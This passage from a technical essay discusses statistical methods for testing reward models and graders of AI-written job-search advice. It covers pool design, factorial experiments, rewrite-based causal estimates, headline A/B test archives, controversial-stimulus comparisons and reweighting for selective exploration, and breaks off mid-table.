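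Determinantal methods often include a quality score so that they select good drafts rather than merely unusual ones. If that score comes from one of the graders under test, the pool will again be skewed toward advice that the grader rates highly. A basic check for relevance and safety is better here.

A related method comes from research on contextual bandits, algorithms that learn which action to take in each context. Zhu, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces*, consider problems with up to millions of possible actions. Trying each one would take far too long, so they assume that the average reward is linear in the action's embedding φ:

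$$\mu(x,a)=\langle\phi(x,a),\,g(x)\rangle$$

The function g, which the algorithm learns, describes how the person's situation affects the value of each feature of the advice. If the embedding has d dimensions, the algorithm can explore with a small set of d actions called a spanner. The embedding of every other action is then a combination of theirs, with coefficients c₁, …, c_d that all lie between −C and C. By linearity, the same combination gives its average reward:

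$$\mu(x,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}c_i\,\mu(x,b_i)$$

where b₁, …, b_d are the actions in the spanner. If a draft lies exactly halfway between two of them, with interview rates of 24% and 20%, its own rate must be 22%. Limiting the coefficients limits the error. If the estimates for the spanner are independent and each has standard error e, the error for any other action is at most Ce√d. Zhu and colleagues' simplest algorithm usually serves the action with the highest predicted reward and explores in a small share of rounds, much like a service with 5% explored cases.

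They needed the linear assumption to find good actions quickly, but a service can test a grader without it. The service can use a spanner to choose its candidates, draw one at random, and weight the outcomes as usual. The estimates for pool-restricted policies are then valid even if the embedding is unrelated to outcomes. The service needs the linear assumption only to estimate how well advice outside the pool would have worked.

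A spanner is also hard to use in practice because it needs one draft for each embedding dimension, and text embeddings often have hundreds or thousands. Each extra candidate leaves fewer people for the rest. A service that wants four candidates must first compress the embeddings to four dimensions. In Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphor data, the two dimensions that captured the most variation accounted for only 25% to 41% of it, and reaching 90% took 60 to 110 dimensions. Compressing to four would probably discard much of the variation between drafts, possibly including the part that affects outcomes.

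### What distance between embeddings misses

Two drafts can have similar embeddings and very different effects. "Phone your old foreman this week" and "Phone your old foreman once you've updated your CV" differ by a few words, but the second may lead to no call at all. Changing the number of applications to send or the person to contact may affect the outcome just as much and the embedding just as little. Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers express the same idea, and the similarity measures tested in *NoveltyBench* also diverged from human judgement.

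Drafts can also be far apart in embedding space but recommend the same thing. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many dimensions the embeddings occupied rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a statistically significant change. A service that selected drafts by distance could therefore choose four that give the same advice in different literary styles. It could also choose off-topic or strange drafts because they are far from the others, so it should remove those first.

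It seems safer to group drafts by recommended action, and to use distance only to choose among drafts in the same group. But grouping by action ignores differences in explanation, which can affect whether people follow the advice. If a feature such as effort or timing might matter, the service can group by it too and compare outcomes.

### How well people predicted the results of a varied pool

Researchers have run at least one large trial of a deliberately varied pool in which people also forecast the results. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week digital programmes meant to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Thirty scientists from 15 universities designed the programmes in small independent teams. A megastudy is a single experiment that tests many treatments on the same population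 with the same outcome, here weekly gym visits. This one included 61,293 members, or roughly 1,100 per programme.

About 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. If none had worked, chance would have produced only one or two such results. The most successful programme gave people a small reward for returning after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a significant effect that lasted beyond the four weeks.

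Impartial judges had forecast the effects but failed to predict which programmes would work best. Like graders, they scored the options without seeing any outcomes. If the researchers had tested only the judges' favourites, they could easily have left out the most successful programme and would have had no way of knowing.

The trial probably understates the judges' accuracy somewhat because, with about 1,100 people per programme, the measured effects are quite noisy. If noise accounted for half the variance in the measured effects, even predictions that matched every true effect would have had a correlation of only about 0.71 with the results. The winning programme's measured effect is also probably too high, as a top pick's score is, because selecting the highest of several noisy values favours those that noise has raised.

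Language models have since done better than this on some experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate people's responses in 70 American survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. That correlation pools 476 effects from different experiments, so it may partly reflect GPT-4's ability to tell experiments with large effects from those with small ones. The outcomes were also answers to survey questions. GPT-4 was much less accurate in a separate analysis of nine megastudies. A newer model might forecast better, but a service would have to test its forecasts on explored cases, as it would any other grader's scores.

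## Pools made by changing the deployed advice

A service can also build its pool from the deployed advice. It changes one thing at a time in the text it would normally send and puts the altered versions in the pool beside the original. The original might tell the warehouse worker to list occupations related to hers, apply for five vacancies in them this week, and ask a counsellor to look over one application. It might also warn her that some of these jobs pay less.

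| Change | Example | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the steps | Put the counsellor's feedback first | Whether it matters what she does first |
| Alter one recommendation | Apply for ten vacancies instead of five | The effect of that number, given the rest of the plan |
| Add or drop a caveat | Leave out the warning about pay | Whether the warning discourages people |
| Change the length | Cut the reasons for each step | Whether people need the reasons |
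| Change the tone | "You should apply" instead of "You could apply" | The effect of firmness |

Two model-written drafts usually differ in many ways, so their outcomes show which works better but not why. If two texts differ only in the number of vacancies and one leads to more interviews, that number caused the difference.

Edited versions suit a service that can't risk unfamiliar advice, such as a health service or a debt charity where a professional must approve every text. The professional only has to check the changes, and everyone in an explored case still receives a course of action the service already considers sound. But a small edit can do harm. If it removes the warning about pay, someone might take a job that doesn't cover her rent, and the interview rate would not show it. A careful service would test adding caveats but wouldn't remove the ones that protect people.

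### Swapping neighbours in search results

An early version of this idea comes from search engines. People mostly click on results near the top of the page, so clicks are a poor guide to which result is better. Radlinski and Joachims saw this on a search engine they ran for an archive of scientific papers, described in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (2006). Users clicked on the fifth result in only about 5% of queries, but they clicked on the fiftieth result more often than that when it was shown first or second.

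Their method, FairPairs, makes small random changes to the order of the results:

1. Toss a coin to decide how to pair the results. Either pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, or leave the first alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on.
2. Swap the two results in each pair with probability one half.
3. If the user clicks on the lower result of a pair, count this as a vote for it over the one above.

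No result moves more than one place, so users hardly notice. Suppose result A normally appears just above result B. In 1,000 searches with A on top, people click A 300 times and B 80 times. In 1,000 searches with B on top, they click B 330 times and A 60 times. The original order alone makes A look far better, by 300 clicks to 80. The fair comparison is between the clicks each result gets in the lower position, and there B does better, by 80 to 60.

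This shows which of the two results is more relevant if two assumptions hold. Clicks must depend on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are. A result's own relevance must also affect its clicks more than the relevance of the result above it does. Radlinski and Joachims checked the second assumption on 44,399 queries over about three months. A poor result on top made people slightly less likely to click on the one below, perhaps because they gave up, but the lower result's own relevance had a much larger effect. The votes also showed that the engine's top three results were in the right order on average.

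Swapping two steps in advice measures something different from swapping two search results. A searcher chooses among the results, so each click can be credited to one of them. A job seeker receives the whole text and has a single outcome, so the swap shows which order leads to more interviews, not which step is more useful. The better order indicates the more useful step only if most people never get past the first one.

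### The cost of small differences

The main drawback of small changes is that they usually have small effects. At a 20% interview rate, the variance of the outcome is 0.16. By Lehr's rule, the number of people needed per version is

$$\frac{16\times0.16}{0.04^2}=1{,}600\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{16\times0.16}{0.01^2}=25{,}600$$

for a difference of 4 percentage points and 1 point respectively. Two different courses of action might well differ by 4 points, but two versions of the same advice will often differ by 1 point or less. Comparing two versions at that level takes 51,200 explored cases, or just over a million cases in all if the service explores 5% of them.

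A factorial design varies several features of the advice at once, so each case helps test every feature. Three features with two options each (the warning present or absent, five vacancies or ten, feedback first or last) make eight possible versions. Suppose the service randomly assigns each of 8,000 people one of these versions, with equal probability. About 1,000 people receive each version, so comparing two single versions can reliably detect only a difference of about 5 points or more. But about 4,000 people receive the warning and 4,000 do not, and the other two features are balanced across these groups. Comparing these two groups can detect a difference of about 2.5 points. The service can test each of the other two features in the same way, using the same 8,000 people.

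Testing the three changes separately against the deployed advice would split the 8,000 people into four groups of 2,000, and the smallest effect each comparison could detect would be about 3.6 points. Separate tests would need 16,000 people to match the factorial design. Even the factorial design needs about 51,200 people, counting both halves, to detect a 1-point effect.

The design also allows a more precise test of a grader than one based on its top-ranked version, which only about 1,000 of the 8,000 people will have received. To test how well the grader judges the warning, the service takes the version each person received and the version that differs only in the warning, and checks which of the two the grader scored higher. Each person was equally likely to receive either one, so about 4,000 people will have received the higher-scoring version and about 4,000 the other. This works even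 if the grader scores the version with the warning higher for some people and lower for others. The service excludes cases in which the two scores are the same.

### When features interact

Comparing everyone who received the warning with everyone who did not gives the warning's average effect over the other features. This average can mislead if the effect depends on those features. Suppose the true interview rates are as follows.

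| | Five vacancies | Ten vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| With the warning | 20% | 22% |
| Without the warning | 22% | 20% |

Removing the warning adds 2 points when the advice asks for five applications and subtracts 2 points when it asks for ten. If the service draws the five-application and ten-application versions equally often, the average effect is zero, and the service might conclude that the warning makes no difference. If it drew the five-application versions three times as often, removing the warning would appear to help by 1 point.

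A grader that had learned this pattern would still do well in the comparison of twins. It would rate the version without the warning higher at five vacancies and the version with the warning higher at ten, and people who received the higher-rated version would do 2 points better.

Measuring the interaction takes many more people than measuring the average effect. The interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half the people, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect. With 8,000 people, the service can reliably detect an interaction only if it is about 5 points or larger, and could easily miss the 4-point one in the table.

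Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, give an example from database repairs proposed by language models. Each repair specified which records to change and how to change them. Ye and Hu replaced the proposed change with the correct one, which made 17 of 108 repairs worse. All 17 included records that the fault had not affected. When a repair includes such records, a milder change can do better than the full correction. Similarly, improving the first step of someone's advice might make the advice worse if the remaining steps don't fit the new one.

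### Why one change brings others with it

All of these comparisons assume that two versions differ only in the intended feature. Ordinary software can guarantee this for some edits, such as swapping two stored steps or deleting a stored sentence. Changing the length or tone requires a rewrite, and a language model that rewrites advice tends to change other things too.

One reason is that the model writes a whole new text instead of cutting words from the old one, so its habits, such as correcting spelling and tidying the layout, affect the result whatever the instruction. Another is that features of ordinary language tend to occur together. A firmer version of the advice will probably lose words like "might" and "perhaps", and so also sound more certain. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that any attempt to change a single variable in a text is a compound treatment, because the new words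 change other things too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel some of these side effects. They wanted to measure how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of a text, such as its length. Comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of the tidying. So they had GPT-4o rewrite each text twice, and compared the two rewrites. For a text y that has the attribute, the estimate is

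$$\delta=R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where R is the reward model's score, Re(y, 0) is a rewrite without the attribute, and Re(·, 1) is a rewrite that restores it. GPT-4o wrote both texts, so both should have the same tidy spelling and layout.

They tested this on film reviews, using an attribute that should not affect the score: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these to start with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero. Over the full set of reviews, adding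 more errors made the single-rewrite estimate worse, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

For widely used reward models, comparing the scores of long and short texts gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than double rewriting did. The models' apparent preference for long answers may therefore come largely from other differences between long and short answers in the data.

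Their proof that the method works assumes that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that the influence of these effects on the score adds to that of the attribute. The first assumption fails if removing a caveat shortens the text and restoring it lengthens the text again. The change in length then remains in the comparison.

*RATE* measures scores, which a grader can give to every version, but each person has an outcome only for the version they receive. A service can still use the idea of comparing two rewrites when it builds a pool. Let A be the deployed advice with its warning, B a rewrite without the warning, and C a rewrite of B that restores it. Suppose the interview rates are 20% for A, 22% for B and 21.5% for C. B's rate is 2 points higher than A's but only half a point higher than C's, so removing the warning adds half a point and the rewriting adds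 the other 1.5. The service would need more than 100,000 people per version to detect the half-point difference, so in practice it may learn only that the warning matters less than the comparison with A suggested.

Screening the rewrites helps but won't catch every error. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to find irrelevant attributes that affect language-model judges. Rewrites can pass its checks and still change the content the judge is supposed to assess, so the paper derives a bound on the resulting error.

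### Causal claims about a feature

Clumsy edits don't bias the weighted estimate for a grader, and neither do mislabelled drafts. But the side effects of an edit matter when explaining why one version did better, or when claiming that a grader is right to reward warnings.

Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, set out what such a claim requires. They call a feature like the warning a latent treatment, since nobody can change it without changing the text. Let Z be 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let B stand for everything else in the text that affects the outcome. The average effect of the feature is

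$$\sum_b\big(\mathbb E[Y(1,b)]-\mathbb E[Y(0,b)]\big)\Pr(B=b)$$

where Y(z, b) is the outcome of a person who receives a text with Z = z and B = b. The average runs over the other features in proportion to how often they occur, as in the factorial design.

Estimating this effect requires consistency and random assignment, as in any explored case. It also requires every combination of the other features to occur both with and without the feature of interest. Whether that happens depends on how the service writes the texts.

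Comparing average outcomes with and without the feature then also requires assuming that the unmeasured features either have no effect on the outcome or are unrelated to the feature of interest. The random draw cannot ensure this, because it determines which person receives which text, not which features occur together in a text. If every version without the warning is also more cheerful, the estimated effect of removing the warning will include the effect of the cheerfulness, however many people take part.

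Political scientists often rely on this assumption without stating it. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two leading journals that used texts as treatments. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, 66% had designs in which another feature could explain the effect, and 97% used only one text per condition. Such single-text experiments estimate the feature's effect in that text alone. Extending the result to other texts requires assuming that the effect does not depend on the rest of the wording.

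Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts for each condition. An advice service could write the warning in ten different ways. Accidental differences would then tend to average out, and the service could measure and adjust for some of the others. Using many versions doesn't remove a difference that all of them share. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) explicitly assume separability, which means that no other feature follows automatically from the one under study. If removing the warning always removes 20 words, no amount of data can separate the warning's effect from the effect of length. The service could solve this by adding a version in which 20 neutral words replace the warning.

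An alternative is to adjust for the other features afterwards using embeddings of the texts, but this is difficult. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) explains that an embedding detailed enough to capture the other features also encodes whether the text has the feature of interest. Texts with and without that feature then never have similar embeddings, so overlap fails. A cruder embedding keeps the overlap but misses some of the features that need adjustment. Feldman and colleagues propose first removing the information about the feature of interest from the embeddings, which reduced the error in their simulations.

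Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, got better results from simple word counts than from two language-model methods when they deliberately introduced confounding into their data. They prefer to avoid both approaches, so they had some people write political arguments and others edit them to change only how much humility they expressed. Anyone can compare an original with its edited version and judge whether anything else changed. From 6,994 ratings of 1,830 texts, they found that humble arguments seemed less aggressive but also less informative and persuasive. A service with a few standard texts could ask its counsellors to edit them in the same way.

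### Headlines for the same story

Upworthy, an American news website, wrote several headlines for each story it tested, sometimes with different images, and showed each visitor one version at random. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results of 32,487 of these tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. In a 2024 correction, they reported that the randomization had probably failed in some tests run between June 2013 and January 2014, which could affect 7,004 tests (22% of the total). They advise researchers to leave that period out of confirmatory work.

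The archive also shows that a single test of similar texts can reliably detect only large differences. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) selected 3,603 tests that compared two headlines, with a median of 3,178 impressions per headline. A typical click rate was about 1%, and by Lehr's rule, a test of that size can reliably detect only improvements that raise the rate to at least about 1.8%. Upworthy did no power analysis to decide how many visitors a test needed, according to Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) in *LOLA*.

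Researchers get around this by pooling many tests. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used 22,743 trials with more than 370 million impressions to estimate how negative words affect clicks. Persson and colleagues used the 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They note that this measures the effect of a question headline as a whole, because the two headlines may also differ in other ways.

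*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used the archive to test how well current models predict which of two headlines for the same story got more clicks. Jung and An left out the faulty period, trained some models on tests from before October 2014, and evaluated all the models on 2,892 later pairs. Qwen3 is a family of open models from Alibaba, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are recent models from Anthropic.

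| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with their results | 71.2% |
| Opus 5.5, asked which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on sentence embeddings | About 75% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on clicks | 82.7% to 87.4%, depending on the training method |

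A small model trained on outcomes did better than a much larger one that only read the headlines. Opus 5.5 matched the simple classifier on a subset of 600 pairs when it had more time to reason and its answer was the majority of five attempts.

These figures overstate the accuracy of all the methods, because Jung and An took only the most clearly different pair from each test, and a third of the later tests had no pair with a significant difference. Choosing among all the headlines for a story, about four, the most accurate model picked the best one 47% of the time. The trained models learned from earlier tests on the same website, so they might do worse with another audience. The archive is public, so Opus 5.5's training data may have included some of the winning headlines, though that could only have raised its score.

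The archive also reveals specific mistakes that models make. Headlines with a question mark got fewer clicks than other headlines for the same story. The untrained Qwen3 8B picked them more often, while Opus 5.5 correctly favored the other headlines, but by less than half the actual effect. A factorial pool could reveal similar mistakes in a grader of advice, such as rewarding a friendly opening that makes people less likely to act.

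### Edits and different courses of action

All eight versions in the factorial example tell the warehouse worker to apply in related occupations. A grader could rank them all correctly and still be wrong about whether she should phone her former employers instead. More cases would not reveal this mistake, or any other mistake about advice missing from the pool.

A grader may also be good at choosing between actions even if it can't tell two wordings apart. If the wordings differ by less than a point and the actions by 4 points, the service should care much more about choosing between actions, so it shouldn't reject a grader just because it fails on edits.

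Jung and An's other experiments suggest that the two skills may need different information. They trained Qwen3 8B on a log of news clicks, where readers chose among different stories instead of seeing one of several headlines for the same story. The model picked the story the reader opened 28.9% of the time, compared with 21.8% for random choice. When it also had the reader's history, it was right 38.2% of the time. The log did not come from a randomized test, and these figures are not directly comparable with those for pairs of headlines. But which story people open seems to depend a good deal on who they are, and the same is probably true of which job-search strategy works for them.

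FairPairs has a similar limit, because a document that the search engine never lists near the top gets few or no votes. Radlinski and Joachims suggest occasionally inserting a random document into the results. A cautious service could similarly add one approved alternative, such as phoning former employers, to its pool of edits.

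## Adding advice on which graders disagree

When two graders pick the same advice for someone, her outcome can't show which grader is better, because their policies differ in value only where their picks differ. In the earlier example, G and H disagreed in 10% of contexts, so only about 3,400 of the 34,000 explored cases contributed to the comparison.

Graders can score every draft before the service gives any advice, so the service can explore only the cases where graders disagree. It then needs 3,400 explored cases instead of 34,000. It still has to see about 34,000 people to find those cases, but the other 30,600 receive the deployed advice.

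### Finding the reversals

Raw scores are a poor measure of how strongly two graders disagree. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts or pools, and two graders may also use different scales. Ranking the drafts separately for each person avoids both problems.

Let r_G(a) be the rank that grader G gives draft a among the n drafts for one person, with 1 the best. Tied drafts share the average of their ranks. If G ranks a above b, the size of the reversal is

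$$D(a,b)=\frac{\min\{\,r_G(b)-r_G(a),\; r_H(a)-r_H(b)\,\}}{n-1}$$

D is positive only if H ranks b above a, and it reaches 1 when each grader's first choice is the other's last. Because D is a minimum, it is large only when both graders clearly separate the two drafts. Suppose the graders rank six drafts for the warehouse worker as follows.

| Draft | Rank by G | Rank by H |
|---|---|---|
| Phone former employers | 1 | 5 |
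| Apply in related occupations | 2 | 1 |
| Tailor each application | 3 | 3 |
| Register with a temporary-work agency | 4 | 4 |
| Take a short course | 5 | 2 |
| Post a CV on a job site | 6 | 6 |

The two top picks, phoning and related occupations, give a D of only 1/5, because G ranks related occupations second. The largest reversal, 3/5, is between phoning and the course, but a pool of top picks would leave out the course. If the service only wants to know which grader to deploy, it should compare the top picks and use D to find people for whom those picks are far apart. If it wants to know which grader orders the drafts better, it should add the course.

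The full procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the drafts with each grader and find the pair with the largest D.
2. Explore the case with a probability that rises with D but never falls to zero.
3. Put the two drafts in the pool with the graders' top picks, the deployed advice and one randomly chosen draft, then freeze the pool and draw from it.
4. Record D, the probability of exploring the case, and every serving probability.

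A short calculation shows why large reversals are worth favouring. Suppose that the drafts' true interview rates and the two graders' errors are all independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_X, σ_G and σ_H. If G predicts that draft a will beat draft b by k points, and H predicts that b will beat a by k points, the expected true advantage of a is

$$k\;\frac{1/\sigma_G^2-1/\sigma_H^2}{1/\sigma_X^2+1/\sigma_G^2+1/\sigma_H^2}$$

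If the standard deviation is 2 points for the true rates, 2 for G's errors and 4 for H's errors, this equals k/3. The draft that G favours is then better by an average of 1 point when the reversal is 3 points, and by 2 points when it is 6. Detecting the 2-point advantage takes only a quarter as many people. If the graders are equally accurate, the expected advantage is zero at every k, as it should be.

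### From image quality to faces

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) presents an early form of this method, used to compare models of human perception. A computer alters an image to make one model's score as high as possible, and then as low as possible, while keeping the other model's score fixed. People compare the two images. If they can easily tell which is better, the model whose score stayed fixed is wrong, because it rated them as equal. The experimenter then swaps the models' roles.

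For example, one model of contrast might use the difference in brightness between a square and its background, and another might divide that difference by the brightness of the background. The first model gives a contrast of 10 to both a square of brightness 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 110 on a background of 100, but the second gives them contrasts of 1 and 0.1. If people see much more contrast in the first square, the difference model is wrong.

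Wang and Simoncelli's main test compared two measures of image quality, mean squared error and structural similarity. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels. Both researchers had helped to devise structural similarity. Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs of images. At medium and high distortion, they could tell apart images with equal mean squared error much more easily than images with equal structural similarity, so structural similarity did better. Both measures failed in one example printed in the paper. Wang and Simoncelli stress that the method can show that a model is wrong but can't prove it right, and they recommend using it alongside ordinary tests.

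For advice, the equivalent is a pair of drafts that G scores equally and H ranks far apart. If the draft that H ranks higher leads to more interviews, G has missed a difference that affects interviews. D is zero for such a pair, so a service whose grader often gives tied scores would have to search for these pairs separately.

*Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) defines a controversial stimulus as an input to which two or more models give clearly distinct responses. The models can't all be right, so people's responses must count against at least one of them. An image of a digit scores high only if model A detects a 7 and no 3 while model B detects a 3 and no 7. The score measures how well each of these conditions is met and takes the minimum, as D does. A computer altered images, starting from random noise, until the score was high.

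Some of the resulting images didn't look like any digit to people, which counted against both models. Similarly, two drafts on which graders disagree can both be worse than the advice already deployed, which is a good reason to keep that advice in the pool.

The advantage over other ways of choosing test items is clearest in a study of faces. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared six neural networks with the same architecture but different training. Participants arranged pairs of computer-generated faces by how different the two faces looked. A separate group of 30 people judged each of the three sets of pairs.

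| How the researchers chose the face pairs | Did one network beat all the others? |
|---|---|
| At random | No |
| Systematically, from identical to very different | No |
| To make the networks' predictions differ | Yes |

People judged the systematic set very consistently, but all six networks predicted their judgments nearly as well as any model could. On the controversial set, a network trained to recover the settings that generated each face did significantly better than the other five, and it did best again on a second controversial set. Golan and colleagues point out that this network had an advantage, because the faces in the experiment came from the same generator as its training faces.

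The method also works for text. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. Random pairs revealed no significant differences in how well nine language models predicted the answers, because the models tended to favour the same sentence. The researchers then searched for pairs in which one model gave an above-median probability to only the first sentence and another model did so for only the second. These pairs revealed many significant differences.

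### A competition between reward models

In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) chose the instructions on which two language models' answers differed most, then asked people to judge the answers. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to graders in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, comparing reward models using one fixed set of answers.

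They took 1,000 prompts from a collection based on six benchmarks and obtained five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every answer. For reward models A and B, the discrepancy on two answers a₁ and a₂ to the same prompt is

$$\big|\,[s'_A(a_1)-s'_A(a_2)]-[s'_B(a_1)-s'_B(a_2)]\,\big|$$

where s′ is a score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they kept the ten answer pairs with the largest discrepancy, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, chose the better answer in each pair, and a statistical model turned the wins and losses into a ranking.

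This formula can give a larger discrepancy when the models agree on which answer is better than when they disagree. If A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.1 and B scores them 0.5 and 0.4, the discrepancy is 0.7, although both models score the first answer higher. If A scores them 0.6 and 0.4 and B scores them 0.4 and 0.6, the order reverses but the discrepancy is only 0.4. The rescaling also lets one extreme score shrink the differences between all of a model's other scores. Using ranks within each prompt would avoid both problems.

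Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its contested pairs. The next model agreed on 74.8%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%. This ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark with fixed questions, where the last-placed model did much better. The new ranking was stable over five runs with different prompts and answers, whereas rankings from randomly chosen pairs varied much more. On a sample of 200 pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

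Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overstate how robust a reward model is. They may be right, but the two rankings also measure different things. Each contest used only the ten most extreme of the 10,000 pairs of answers from the 1,000 prompts, or 0.1%. A model could do badly on those pairs and still be the better choice for ordinary prompts.

### When outcomes decide

All of these studies had human or model judges who could see both options. A breast cancer trial called MINDACT relied on patients' outcomes instead. *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* reports that the trial enrolled 6,693 women and estimated each woman's risk with a genetic test of the tumour and with a formula based on clinical features. Women at low risk on both measures received no chemotherapy, and women at high risk on both received it. The trial randomized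 treatment only where the two measures disagreed, as *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions* explains.

Among women with high clinical risk and low genetic risk, 94.7% of those who went without chemotherapy were alive and free of distant spread after five years. The figure was about 1.5 percentage points higher with chemotherapy, but *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* notes that the trial was too small to settle this comparison. Lehr's rule calls for about 3,100 women per treatment, and this group had 1,550 in total. *The Evolution of Targeted Therapies in Early Hormone Receptor-Positive, HER2-Negative Breast Cancer* reports that results differed by age after longer follow-up. Women over 50 could safely go without chemotherapy, but among younger women, 94% of those who had it remained free of distant spread, compared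 with 89% of those who didn't. The better measure to follow therefore seems to depend on the patient's age, and an average over all the disagreements would hide this.

An advice service faces the same lack of precision. A judge can read two drafts and pick one immediately, but a job seeker receives only one draft, so comparing outcomes requires at least two people. Suppose the better draft leads to interviews for 24% of people and the worse one for 20%. If the service gives each draft to one person, only the person with the better draft gets an interview 19% of the time, and only the other person does 15% of the time. In the remaining 66% of cases, both get an interview or neither does.

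Ten pairs were enough for each contest between reward models, but a service needs about 1,700 people per draft to detect this difference. It would never find enough cases among the most extreme 0.1% of disagreements, so it has to accept smaller reversals. Ten graders form 45 pairings, which would take about 153,000 explored cases if each pairing needed its own 3,400. A service can reduce this number by choosing drafts that split the graders. If five graders favour one draft and five favour the other, each outcome contributes to 25 of the 45 comparisons.

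Disagreements about style are another problem. Luo and colleagues print a contested pair of answers to the question of what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that a fall might kill it, that the others won't follow, and that a 1958 Disney film popularized the myth that they would. Claude preferred the more comprehensive answer, and one of the reward models preferred the shorter one. A judge asked to choose will always pick one, but people may do equally well with either piece of advice if the two differ only in this way.

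If half of the selected disagreements have no effect on outcomes, the average difference between the graders' picks is half as large, and the service needs four times as many people to detect it. To select fewer of these disagreements, the service can group drafts by recommended action, as in a varied pool, and count a reversal only when the two drafts recommend different actions. Some disagreements over wording affect whether people follow the advice, so the service could keep a few of those.

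### Accuracy on contested cases

Cases chosen because graders disagree on them are almost useless for measuring the graders' overall accuracy. When two graders order a pair of drafts in opposite ways, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies on such pairs always average 50%, however good or bad the graders are. The ten reward models' rates of agreement with Claude average 49.9%, which suggests that nearly all the selected pairs were ones that two graders had ordered in opposite ways.

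Suppose G and H order 80% of draft pairs the same way, and G is right on 70% of the rest. Their overall accuracy depends on how often they are right when they agree.

| Share of agreed pairs that both get right | G, all pairs | H, all pairs | G, contested pairs | H, contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 54% | 46% | 70% | 30% |

The contested pairs are identical in both rows. Combined with the 20% disagreement rate, they correctly imply that G is 8 points more accurate than H, but they don't show whether either grader is good. In the face study, Golan and colleagues accordingly treat accuracy on a controversial set as a statistic for comparing models "rather than as an absolute benchmark".

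Even the comparison can go wrong if the service explores only the largest reversals. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte included ordinary test images as well as controversial ones in their experiments. For handwritten digits, the model that best predicted people's responses overall did worse on the ordinary images than several lower-ranked models. For photographs of objects, too, the best model overall was not the best on the ordinary images.

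The remedy is to keep exploring some cases at random, record the probability of exploring each one, and reweight. Let s(x) be the probability that the service explores a case with context x, and M the number of all cases, explored or not. The difference between the graders' policies is then

$$\hat V_G-\hat V_H=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\ \text{explored}}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=t_G\}-\mathbf 1\{a_i=t_H\}}{s(x_i)\,p(a_i\mid x_i,C_i)}\,y_i$$

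The only new term is s(x) in the denominator. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes the same correction for algorithms that choose which examples people should label.

In the following example, G's picks do much better when the graders disagree strongly, but H's picks do slightly better when they disagree mildly, which happens more often.

| Type of case | Cases in 100,000 | Advantage of G's pick | Chance of exploring | Explored cases |
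|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reversal | 2,000 | +6 points | 50% | 1,000 |
| Small reversal | 18,000 | −1 point | 5% | 900 |
| Same pick | 80,000 | 0 | 5% | 4,000 |

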